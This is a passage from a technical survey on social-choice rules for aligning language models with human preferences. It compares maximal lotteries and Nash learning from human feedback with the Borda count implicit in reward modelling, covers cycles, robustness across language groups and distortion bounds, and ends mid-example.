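*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries follow from versions of the conditions in Arrow's theorem if voters compare whole lotteries and their preferences have a certain structure. A value's odds can still depend on which other values are on the list. In the 12-person example, autonomy is twice as likely as honesty, but if kindness is dropped, honesty beats autonomy by 9 to 3 and gets a probability of 1. The theorem's independence condition still holds because it applies to how the group compares lotteries over honesty and autonomy, and dropping kindness doesn't change that comparison.

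Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, proposed a variant called maximal lottery-lotteries in 2022. The system first draws a lottery and then draws an option from it. Voters judge the lotteries, so a mixture of options can itself win support as a compromise. But the developer must also learn how people feel about risk, which isn't recorded in their rankings.

### Training a model towards the lottery

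*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) describes an urn process, published by Brandl and Brandt in 2024, that illustrates how training could find these odds. The urn starts with balls in a different colour for each option. Each step draws two balls, asks a random voter which of the two options is better, repaints the losing ball in the winner's colour and puts both back. Very occasionally, the process repaints a ball at random. Under some technical assumptions, the average mix of colours approaches the maximal lottery without anyone calculating a margin. Heymann adapts the process to neural networks and tests it on artificial data. One advantage is that options that keep losing become rare, so annotators spend less time on them.

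Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies a similar idea to language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gave the method its name, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying the underlying learning problem. In the self-play version of Swamy and colleagues, training works like this:

1. Annotators compare pairs of responses, as in RLHF.
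2. The developer fits a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It does not give each response a score, so it can represent a cycle.
3. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
4. The preference model compares each response with the others. A response's reward is its average predicted win rate.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.
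6. The updated policy writes new responses, and steps 4 to 6 repeat.

Self-play differs from ordinary RLHF in the opponents each response faces. A Borda score is a win rate against a fixed set of responses, whereas in self-play the opponents change with the policy. In the five-person example from the first section, honesty won the Borda count because it beat autonomy by a landslide. Self-play also favours honesty at first if all three values start equally likely. But autonomy keeps losing and soon disappears from the policy, so honesty's landslide over it no longer counts. Kindness then wins, because three of the five people prefer it to honesty.

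When there is a cycle, the policy may keep moving. If the model in the 12-person example mostly favours honesty, kindness earns the highest reward. Once the model mostly favours kindness, autonomy earns the highest reward, and then honesty again. At probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, each value wins exactly half its comparisons, so all three earn the same reward and nothing pushes the policy towards any of them. The self-play algorithm reaches these probabilities by averaging the policies from all the rounds.

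Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of this game is the maximal lottery if ties count as half a win. The original NLHF formula left ties out, but the omission makes no difference if annotators with no preference pick at random.

In practice developers usually keep RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the KL penalty. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, but it is generally not the maximal lottery. At this equilibrium, the probability of a response y is proportional to

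(starting probability of y) × e^(w(y)/τ)

where w(y) is y's win rate against the trained policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer y to the only alternative, z, and the starting model writes y 10 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.01, the trained model writes y 94 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.05 it does so only 23 per cent of the time, even though y is the Condorcet winner. A strong penalty can therefore cost the method its Condorcet consistency.

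It also matters what the penalty pulls the model towards. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training text. People who wrote more are more likely to be the dictator, and few people would choose that as a voting system.

Researchers have also worked on making training converge reliably. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduces Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Its final policy reaches the penalised equilibrium without averaging. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability when a parametrised model represents the policy, but also finds that training may be unstable. To address this, it proposes Nash Prox, which uses a proximal point method to limit how far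 the policy moves in each round.

### Experiments with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour out of red, blue and green, and trained it on the preferences of invented populations. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each recording which of two colours a randomly chosen member preferred. They trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with self-play, both without a KL penalty.

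| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people with rotated rankings | Always one colour, green in the reported run | About 33 per cent each |

In the first two rows, RLHF's answer changes from blue to red when green is added, though nobody changed their mind about red and blue. In the third row, all three colours have equal Borda scores, and RLHF turned a small chance variation in sampling or training into a firm preference.

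These results match the mathematics, but the test was easy. The self-play system looked up the actual share of votes for each pair of colours, so it did not have to predict preferences between responses that nobody had compared. The even split in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers encouraged exploration and made 10 per cent of each training batch an even sample of the colours, which could push the model towards equal shares. A cycle with unequal margins, where the right answer might be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, would be a harder test.

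### Changing the payoff of the game

NLHF uses the predicted share of votes as the payoff, but other payoffs are possible. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace a vote share t with a transformed payoff Ψ(t) and identify which transformations preserve the method's good properties. They assume that no two responses tie. The results in the last two rows also require that Ψ has no jump at one half.

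| Property | Condition on the payoff |
|---|---|
| Always selects the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| Also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Always stays inside the Smith set | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

The first condition is reassuring for developers because preference models are never exact. If a model's errors act like a change of payoff, training still finds the Condorcet winner as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right. Staying in the Smith set is harder because the predicted shares for "y over z" and "z over y" must add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

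All three properties leave the odds within a cycle open. Each of these payoffs keeps the lottery inside the Smith set, but they give different odds in the 12-person example:

| Payoff | Honesty | Autonomy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Logarithm of the odds, log(t/(1 − t)) | 16% | 33% | 52% |
| Win or lose only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Margin cubed | 3% | 22% | 75% |

A developer who wants a reason to use the plain margins has to find it elsewhere, for example in population-consistency.

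Shi and colleagues also examine whether game-based training can achieve preference matching, in which the model gives each response in proportion to its support. If 51 per cent of people prefer y to z, a matching policy produces y 51 per cent of the time, while a maximal lottery always produces y. They prove that no payoff can produce matching if it depends smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target shares, does not depend on the total number of responses, and has to work for every target. Matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on the number of responses, but for a language model that number is huge and unknown. Game-based training therefore offers little to someone who wants minorities to get a share of the outcomes. The lottery spreads probability because majorities conflict, so a minority that loses to the same majority every time gets nothing.

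### How often cycles occur

The choice between a lottery and ranked pairs matters more the more often cycles occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under general preferences the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, which rules out an exact reward model. The result assumes what voting theorists call an impartial culture, in which each annotator's ranking is an independent random draw and all rankings are equally likely.

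The probability of a majority cycle grows mainly with the number of responses, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes it as growing with the number of annotators. With only three options, the probability in an impartial culture, where each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, levels off at about 9 per cent as the number of voters grows. But 100 responses contain 33 separate groups of three, each with a 9 per cent chance of forming a cycle. The probability that none of them does is about 0.91 to the power of 33, or roughly 5 per cent.

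This argument has two weaknesses as a case for lotteries. First, real annotators share a language and many values, so their rankings are far from random. Second, a cycle among 100 responses may involve only bad ones. Such a cycle would still prevent a reward model from matching the majority preferences exactly, but the lottery matters only when the cycle is among the top responses.

Real votes, however, suggest that cycles at the top are rare. The elections that Foley and Maskin studied almost always had a Condorcet winner. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two AI models. So there was no cycle at the top, although pooling votes across many prompts may hide cycles on particular questions.

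*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports tests closer to reward modelling, using people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. As the reward model distinguished more items, a single score per item fitted the pooled preferences less well. Cycles would have this effect, but so do other patterns. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer A to C, there is no cycle. Yet the Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit all three figures, because it predicts from the first two that 80 per cent prefer A to C.

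Comparisons by AI judges need extra care because a single judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Such a cycle could come from an unreliable judge rather than a conflict of values.

The practical need for lotteries in alignment is therefore uncertain. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that one response will seldom beat all others to a prompt like "Summarize the French Revolution", and suggest that any summary from the Smith set would be adequate. That works if the Smith set is a small group of good summaries. If majority preferences cycled as often as they do under the impartial culture assumption, the set could include almost every possible summary, and choosing from it would rule out very few.

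### Are the odds arbitrary, and can behaviour stay stable?

Many people will find it strange for an assistant to choose between honesty and kindness by lot. Supporters can reply that the alternatives are arbitrary too, since the winner in a cycle often depends on which voting rule the developer chose, while a maximal lottery at least derives its odds from the votes.

But the odds are hard to explain. In the 12-person example, honesty has more first places than autonomy and beats it by 9 to 3, yet it is half as likely to be drawn. Autonomy gets the larger chance because it is the only value that beats kindness, so it has to offset kindness in the lottery. That makes sense in a game, but people who voted for honesty may not think it treats their votes fairly.

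A lottery also makes behaviour less predictable. Two users with the same question could get answers that favour different values, and so could one user who asks twice. A change in which value comes first is more serious than the usual variation in a language model's wording, and it makes the model harder to test. A developer could instead draw once and keep the result until the next version. This would make the model consistent, and the lottery would still be unbeaten in expectation before the draw. However, NLHF trains a policy that draws again for every response, so a developer who wants a fixed default would have to add the single draw as a separate step.

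### Sensitivity to who is in the sample

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate a more technical problem with a hypothetical in which English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users compare three AI models. Every head-to-head contest ends 80 to 20. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. The results among Spanish speakers are the same except that model 3 beats model 1, which creates a cycle.

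If 51 per cent of the sample is English-speaking, model 1 wins both its contests in the pooled vote and the lottery is certain to choose it. At 49 per cent, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery becomes 49.5 per cent for model 1, 1 per cent for model 2 and 49.5 per cent for model 3. A two-point change in the share of English speakers roughly halves model 1's chance. Ranked pairs would choose model 1 in both cases, because it would discard the narrow defeat. So the lottery can be less stable than a deterministic rule, even though people often expect randomising to soften sharp changes.

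Real groups disagree this much. Khalaf and colleagues divided LMArena votes by the language of the prompt and found that, for the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups would disagree about which model was better 42 to 47 per cent of the time. The overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did noticeably worse with some language groups than with others.

Their remedy is the robust lottery. The developer specifies how far the mix of groups might differ from the sample, then chooses the lottery with the best worst-case expected result across those mixes. If any mix is possible, the robust lottery in the example gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3. It wins at least 40 per cent of comparisons in each group, whichever model it faces. Model 1 alone would win only 20 per cent against model 3 in the Spanish group.

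With four language groups on LMArena, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. When Khalaf and colleagues tested it on held-back votes, it did better with the least satisfied groups and slightly worse with the most satisfied ones. The gap between win rates on the original and held-back votes fell from about 6 per cent for the ordinary maximal lottery to about 2 per cent for the most cautious version.

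Robust lotteries give up population-consistency, one of the two conditions that single out maximal lotteries, and they are not Condorcet-consistent on the pooled votes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro won the overall vote, but the robust lottery gave some probability to other models. An option is guaranteed to win only if no group's majority prefers another option to it. The developer must also decide which groups count, and dividing people by language may protect different minorities from dividing them by religion or politics.

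## The case for Borda scores

In the five-person example from the first section, honesty won the Borda count even though kindness was the Condorcet winner. Borda's defenders think that was the right result.

The economist Eric Maskin, writing with Foley, recommends Condorcet rules for political elections. But in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict and that a more reasonable version leads to the Borda count.

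### What a ranking reveals about strength of preference

Arrow's condition lets the group's ranking of honesty against kindness depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose the two people who favour honesty move autonomy to the bottom of their lists:

| | Two people | Three people | Honesty | Kindness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Honesty, autonomy, kindness | Kindness, honesty, autonomy | 7 | 6 | 2 |
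| After | Honesty, kindness, autonomy | Kindness, honesty, autonomy | 7 | 8 | 0 |

Nobody has changed how they rank honesty against kindness, but the Borda winner changes from honesty to kindness. Maskin uses an example of the same form, with groups of 45 and 55 per cent, and thinks the change is reasonable. The two people first ranked another value between honesty and kindness, which suggests that they saw a wide gap. They then ranked the two next to each other, so the gap is probably smaller and the majority has a better claim.

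The inference needs very little information. Suppose someone prefers honesty to kindness, and their first, second and third choices among honesty, kindness and autonomy are worth 10, 6 and 1 to them. The gap between honesty and kindness is 9 if autonomy ranks between them, 4 if it ranks last and 5 if it ranks first. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap between best and worst is the largest. An observer with no prior reason to treat the options differently should therefore expect a wider gap when something ranks in between. Maskin adds that, without further information, rankings support no other inference of this kind. An observer can't tell, for example, whether the gap is wider when autonomy ranks first or when it ranks last.

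Maskin's modified independence condition allows for exactly this much. The group must rank x against y the same way in two profiles if every voter

- ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
- puts the same number of other options between them in both.

In the table, the second requirement fails for two people, so the result may change. The condition still blocks spoilers. In the earlier vote on medical questions, moving "refuse" from the top of 30 lists to the bottom never put it between free answers and answers with warnings, so the condition requires the group's ranking of those two to stay the same. Plurality voting and instant runoff both violate the condition.

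Maskin's theorem adds conditions that almost every standard rule meets. The rule must accept any profile, treat voters alike and options alike, respond when voters move an option up, and avoid sudden jumps in the outcome. Also, if several groups separately produce the same strict ranking, its top option must come top when they vote together. The Borda count is the only rule that meets all these conditions and modified independence. Gendler showed in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) that other rules qualify without the condition on groups. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. In *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (2025), Barokas and Nitzan extend the result to finite electorates by requiring that small changes in preferences don't affect the outcome too much.

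To see how Borda avoids cycles, suppose every voter holds one of the three rotated rankings. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, the three values must tie by symmetry. In these rankings, voters who prefer honesty to autonomy place the two next to each other, while voters who prefer autonomy place kindness between them. Under modified independence, the result for this pair can therefore depend only on the share of voters who prefer honesty. That share is two thirds at the tie, so honesty ranks above autonomy only if more than two thirds prefer it.

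In the 12-person cycle from the previous section, honesty passes this test against autonomy with 9 votes, and kindness passes it against honesty with exactly the required 8. Autonomy fails it against kindness with 7. Honesty and kindness tie with 13 Borda points each, and autonomy comes last with 10, although the maximal lottery gave autonomy a higher probability than honesty.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the observer can't tell the options apart. Maskin defends this assumption for a society that adopts a rule before knowing what it will vote on, but a developer usually knows the options in advance. If autonomy as the survey describes it is almost the same as honesty, ranking it between honesty and kindness is little evidence of how strongly a respondent prefers one to the other, and such near-duplicates can distort a Borda count. With only two options, no third option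 can be ranked between them to indicate strength of preference, and Borda is the same as majority rule.

Asking people directly how strongly they feel would avoid having to infer it. But people might exaggerate, and Maskin also objects that we can check a ranking by offering someone a choice, while no comparable test exists for strength of preference.

### Merging two groups of voters

An older argument comes from the game theorist Peyton Young, who proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies four conditions. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, describe them and compare them with the conditions behind some related rules. In plain words they are:

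- Neutrality: renaming the options renames the winners and changes nothing else.
- Consistency: if two separate groups have winners in common, those options and no others win when the groups merge.
- Faithfulness: with a single voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every majority margin is zero, all the options tie.

Young showed in 1975 that if a rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, consistency leaves only systems that award fixed points by rank. Cancellation then determines the spacing between the points. If one person ranks honesty first, autonomy second and kindness third, and another ranks them in reverse, every pairwise margin is zero, so cancellation requires all three values to tie. Plurality voting fails because it gives autonomy no points. For a tie, the points for first and last place must add up to twice the points for second, so the steps between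 ranks must be equal. Faithfulness ensures that higher ranks earn more points.

Condorcet rules that work from the margins generally satisfy cancellation too. They part from Borda over consistency, as nine people can show:

| Group | Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | Honesty, autonomy, kindness |
| One | 2 | Autonomy, kindness, honesty |
| One | 2 | Kindness, honesty, autonomy |
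| Two | 2 | Honesty, kindness, autonomy |
| Two | 1 | Kindness, honesty, autonomy |

Group one is symmetrical, so all three values tie. Group two prefers honesty to kindness by 2 to 1 and ranks autonomy last. Consistency therefore requires honesty to win when the groups merge, and honesty does win the Borda count, with 11 points to kindness's 10. But kindness is the Condorcet winner among all nine people, because it beats both honesty and autonomy by 5 to 4.

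Condorcet's own example with 81 voters works the same way. Thirty divide evenly among the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, and three more among ACB, CBA and BAC. The remaining 48 all put C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20. If the first 33 cancel out, B should win, as it does under Borda.

A Condorcet supporter can reply that the symmetrical voters don't cancel out. Four of the six people in group one prefer kindness to honesty, and it would be strange to let their views on autonomy erase that preference when comparing kindness with honesty.

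Borda's defenders answer that the six people as a group have given no reason to favour any value over another.

Goto and Nakada cite a 1978 proof by Young and Arthur Levenglick that no voting rule satisfies both consistency and Condorcet consistency. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by randomising. The Copeland and Kemeny rules satisfy only the weaker condition on groups in Maskin's theorem.

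The Borda count also never selects an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Such an option has a negative total margin, and since all options' totals add up to zero, some other option must score higher. Borda is the only points system with this guarantee. In the earlier example with 15 people and four defaults, minimax chose D even though it lost to every other default, whereas Borda ranks D last.

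For the same reason, a Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it can never come last. The Baldwin rule uses this fact to combine the two approaches. It removes the option with the lowest Borda score, recounts and repeats. In the five-person example, autonomy is removed first, and kindness then beats honesty by 3 to 2. The Nanson rule instead removes, in each round, every option that scores average or below. Both rules are Condorcet-consistent, so they give up full consistency. The University of Melbourne has used such rules. Marquette, Michigan, also used them until 1933, when it repealed them because counting was costly and complex.

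### Why reward models rank by Borda score

Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model in the usual way amounts to a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Each response has its own score r(y), and the data cover every pair equally often. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is

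−P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

The proof takes four steps:

1. Differentiate the pair's loss with respect to r(y). The result is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share of votes for y minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero for each y. So the sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals the sum over z of P(y, z), which is y's Borda score divided by the number of voters.
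3. Add ½ to both sides, as if y also tied with itself. The left side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses, including y. This function is the same for every response.
4. Every term of f rises with t, so f is strictly increasing. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

For the five-person example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for honesty, 1.24 for kindness and 0 for autonomy. They predict these votes:

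| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over kindness | 40% | 58% |
| Honesty over autonomy | 100% | 82% |
| Kindness over autonomy | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts each value's total correctly. For example, honesty's actual and predicted shares both add up to 140 per cent. But the model predicts the wrong winner in the first contest, and so ranks honesty above the Condorcet winner.

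Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning on that ranking selects the Borda winner every time, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes. With a penalty, training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Honesty's lead of about 0.3 then multiplies its odds against kindness by 1.4 if β is 1 and by 21 if β is 10.

*Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, gives a similar result for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The chapter says that each response's probability changes in proportion to its Borda score, but its argument shows only that ranking the responses by either quantity gives the same order.

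An and Du note that developers often apply the Borda count without intending to. They conclude that it may be a perfectly good rule, but that developers should choose their rule deliberately.

### What the theorem assumes

The equivalence holds under these conditions:

- Training can set each response's score freely.
- The data show the true share of votes for each pair, which in effect means unlimited data.
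- Every response faces opponents drawn in the same way.
- The labels preserve split votes.
- The loss has a finite minimum.

*Aggregation* assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly, but the proof never uses this assumption, and the formula fails for the five people in the table.

The last condition can fail when everyone prefers one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a single minimum and preserves the Borda order.

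How developers choose pairs matters more in practice. If some responses appear more often than others, the result is a weighted Borda score, in which frequent opponents count for more. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem allows for this. If the pairing itself is uneven, the order can change. Suppose annotators in the five-person example never compare honesty with autonomy. Honesty then gets no credit for its large win over autonomy, and the reward model puts kindness first. *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may oversample long or controversial responses, and that different annotators may judge different pairs.

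Real reward models also break the first two conditions. They learn from a small sample, and their scores for different responses depend on the same parameters, so they can rank a response below one that everyone likes less. The theorem is a good guide to which ranking the loss favours when people disagree, but it doesn't guarantee that a deployed model follows the Borda order.

### Majorities, compromise and blandness

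The main complaint against Borda is that a majority's first choice can lose, even when the majority is very large. Suppose 100 people rank ten responses, with 89 putting A first and B second, and the other 11 putting B first and A last. A gets 801 points and B gets 811, so B wins. With n options, a majority's first choice can lose in this way if the majority is smaller than (n − 1)/n.

Borda's defenders can point out that nobody ranks B below second, while 11 people rank A last of the ten. This is a serious reason to choose B if those 11 people find A offensive or harmful, but a poor one if the other eight responses are all good and the differences are small. The rankings don't show which is the case.

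The other complaint is that Borda rewards blandness, because a response that everyone finds fairly good can beat one that many people love and others dislike. An and Du suggest that this could help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", but they don't test the effect of the voting rule separately from that of safety training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with artificial data, using options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, while one at or above 0.8 was worth twice its number half the time and nothing otherwise, as if two halves of a population disagreed about it. An option's average value therefore always equalled its number, but the Borda score halved at 0.8, from about 0.90 to 0.45, and the learned scores closely followed it. A majority vote between an option just below 0.8 and one above it would be a tie.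 Borda would break the tie in favour of the lower-numbered option, which suits both halves, even though the other has a higher average value.

Borda scores and Condorcet rules can both favour bland options. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Avoiding what many people strongly dislike is a reasonable aim for a default answer to a contested moral question, but when the request is for a poem, it could remove whatever made the best poems distinctive.

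The objection that Borda can override majorities is harder to answer, because this is what separates it from its rival. Maskin observes that strength of preference is central to welfare economics, even if one thinks it has no place in elections. Borda has the better case if setting an assistant's default is like choosing a policy for its effects on people's lives. The philosopher William MacAskill has also proposed it for combining moral theories. But if the default needs the consent of the people who live with it, a developer would struggle to justify the result to 89 people out of 100 who preferred another option.

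## The case for strength of preference and for minority shares

Majority rule and the Borda count both start from rankings and can let one side win every time. Some critics object that rankings leave out how much people care, and others object to letting a 51 per cent majority decide every response.

The first objection is easiest to see with only two options. Suppose five people judge whether an assistant should include graphic detail when it answers questions about violent events. Each option has a value to each person between 0 and 1:

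| Voters | Graphic detail | No graphic detail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average of all five | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Graphic detail wins by 3 to 2. It is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner, and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. But the three people who prefer it gain very little and the other two lose a lot, so average welfare would be much higher without it.

This argument needs a common scale for different people's values, which supporters of rankings hoped to avoid. It also needs a limit on how much one person can count. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, give the example of a single voter whose preference is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's. They rule this out by giving all voters the same total weight to spread over the features they care about. That is a moral choice as well as a technical one,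 because some people may have more at stake.

Developers could ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The annotators said this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing between the responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, so the amounts were not just noise.

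However, Whitfill and Slocum wanted to help one developer make trade-offs between prompts, such as fixing a dangerous medical error before polishing the style of two other answers. They did not try to weigh one person's interests against another's. Money is a poor scale for comparing people's interests, since a rich person can offer more for something they care about less. Whitfill and Slocum rescale each annotator's amounts to the same spread, which removes the effect of wealth but also any real difference in how much people care.

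### Why comparisons don't reveal average welfare

Whether annotators' choices between two responses reveal average welfare depends on the response curve F, which turns a gap in value into a probability of choosing. If r_i(y) is the value of response y to person i, the share of votes for y over z is

P(y, z) = the average over all people of F(r_i(y) − r_i(z))

Researchers usually assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry curve, F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηt)), where t is the gap in value between two responses and η measures how sharply people distinguish between them. With η = 5, someone picks the better response 62 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99 per cent of the time when the gap is 1. The second gap is ten times as large, but it moves the probability only about four times as far from 50 per cent.

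Because the curve flattens, very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose 20 per cent of people value y above z by 1, and the other 80 per cent value z above y by 0.1. On average y is better by 0.12, but with η = 5 it gets almost exactly half the votes. It would also get about half if everyone were indifferent, or if the two responses were swapped so that z was better by 0.12. More votes on this pair would not help a developer tell these populations apart.

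A straight response curve would solve the problem, because the average of F would then depend only on the average gap. With F(t) = ½ + t/2, y would get 56 per cent of the votes, and the developer could calculate the average gap of 0.12 from that share. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that with the usual curve, nobody can learn average values from anonymous comparisons.

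Comparisons still carry some information about strength of preference, because people with mild preferences choose less consistently. They carry less of it as people get better at picking what they prefer. In the example about graphic detail, the three people in the majority waver so much at η = 5 that "no graphic detail" gets 62 per cent of the recorded votes. Once η is above about 16, they choose reliably enough for graphic detail to win.

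*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives an exception, in which one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. The paper describes each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features. It assumes that every person's weights have the same overall size, and that the developer can ask about any combination of features. The result depends heavily on the assumption about size. Under that assumption, someone who cares little about one feature must care more about another, so the model excludes people who are nearly indifferent to everything.

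### What richer answers would add

Even in that model, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequal the results are. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Average welfare is the same, but a developer who wants to avoid large losses would prefer the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, is also higher for the first. Votes between the two split evenly, as they would if everybody were indifferent.

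A second answer from each person would help distinguish indifference from a split between two camps. If a developer asked everyone about the same pair twice, and each answer were independent of the other, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time. In a population split between two camps with gaps of 1, only about 1 per cent of people would do so at η = 5. Real people would remember their first answer, so the developer would ask about two different pairs instead, and would have to record which answers came from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in their model. One comparison is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong.

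Other kinds of data could help in a similar way. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals essentially everything about the distribution of values. They also mention response times. Someone who answers quickly may have a stronger preference than someone who hesitates, although a slow answer could just mean that the responses were long.

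### How much welfare a rule can lose

Comparisons don't identify the option with the highest average welfare, so researchers measure how far short of it a rule can fall. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average welfare, while one with a distortion of 4 may deliver only a quarter of it.

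With ordinary rankings, Condorcet methods and Borda can both have infinite distortion. In the earlier case, three people have different favourites but all rank a fourth option second. That option is the Condorcet winner and can also be the Borda winner, yet it is worth nothing to anyone if each person values only their favourite. Plurality voting has the lowest worst-case distortion of any rule without lotteries. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, regard this as a weakness of the measure, because few voting theorists would recommend plurality.

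They get more useful results by assuming that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry curve with the same η. If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many options. For large η this is about η/2. NLHF, which trains towards the maximal lottery, achieves exactly this bound. Without a KL penalty, RLHF selects the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most D². For large η its worst case is at least about η, so it lies somewhere between order η and order η².

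| Sharpness η | Best possible, achieved by NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof for NLHF is short:

1. The maximal lottery gets at least half the votes against every option, including the option with the highest average welfare.
2. The response curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4. Its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1 is smaller by a factor of D.
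3. An option can therefore get half the votes against a better one only if its average welfare is at least 1/D of the better option's.

A Borda score compares options only through their results against other opponents, so the proof for Borda uses the third step twice and gives a bound of D².

Gölz and colleagues use an example in which a small group has an intense preference to show that no rule can do better. Suppose that, out of a thousand responses, 20 per cent of people value one at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With η = 5, every contest is practically a tie. The response favoured by the small group has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the votes don't reveal which response it is.

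Asking each person more questions could reveal strength of preference, but most standard rules would not use the information. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any rule that rarely selects an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Borda and maximal lotteries both have this property, which their supporters count as a strength. Maximising welfare sometimes requires choosing an option that loses to every alternative by majority vote.

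### Results under a KL limit

If a KL limit keeps the model close to its starting point, NLHF's guarantee still holds against the best policy that moves no further from that point. RLHF can do far worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in η. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited.

The following version of Gölz and colleagues' example has 10,000 people, three responses and η = 10:

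| Voters | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

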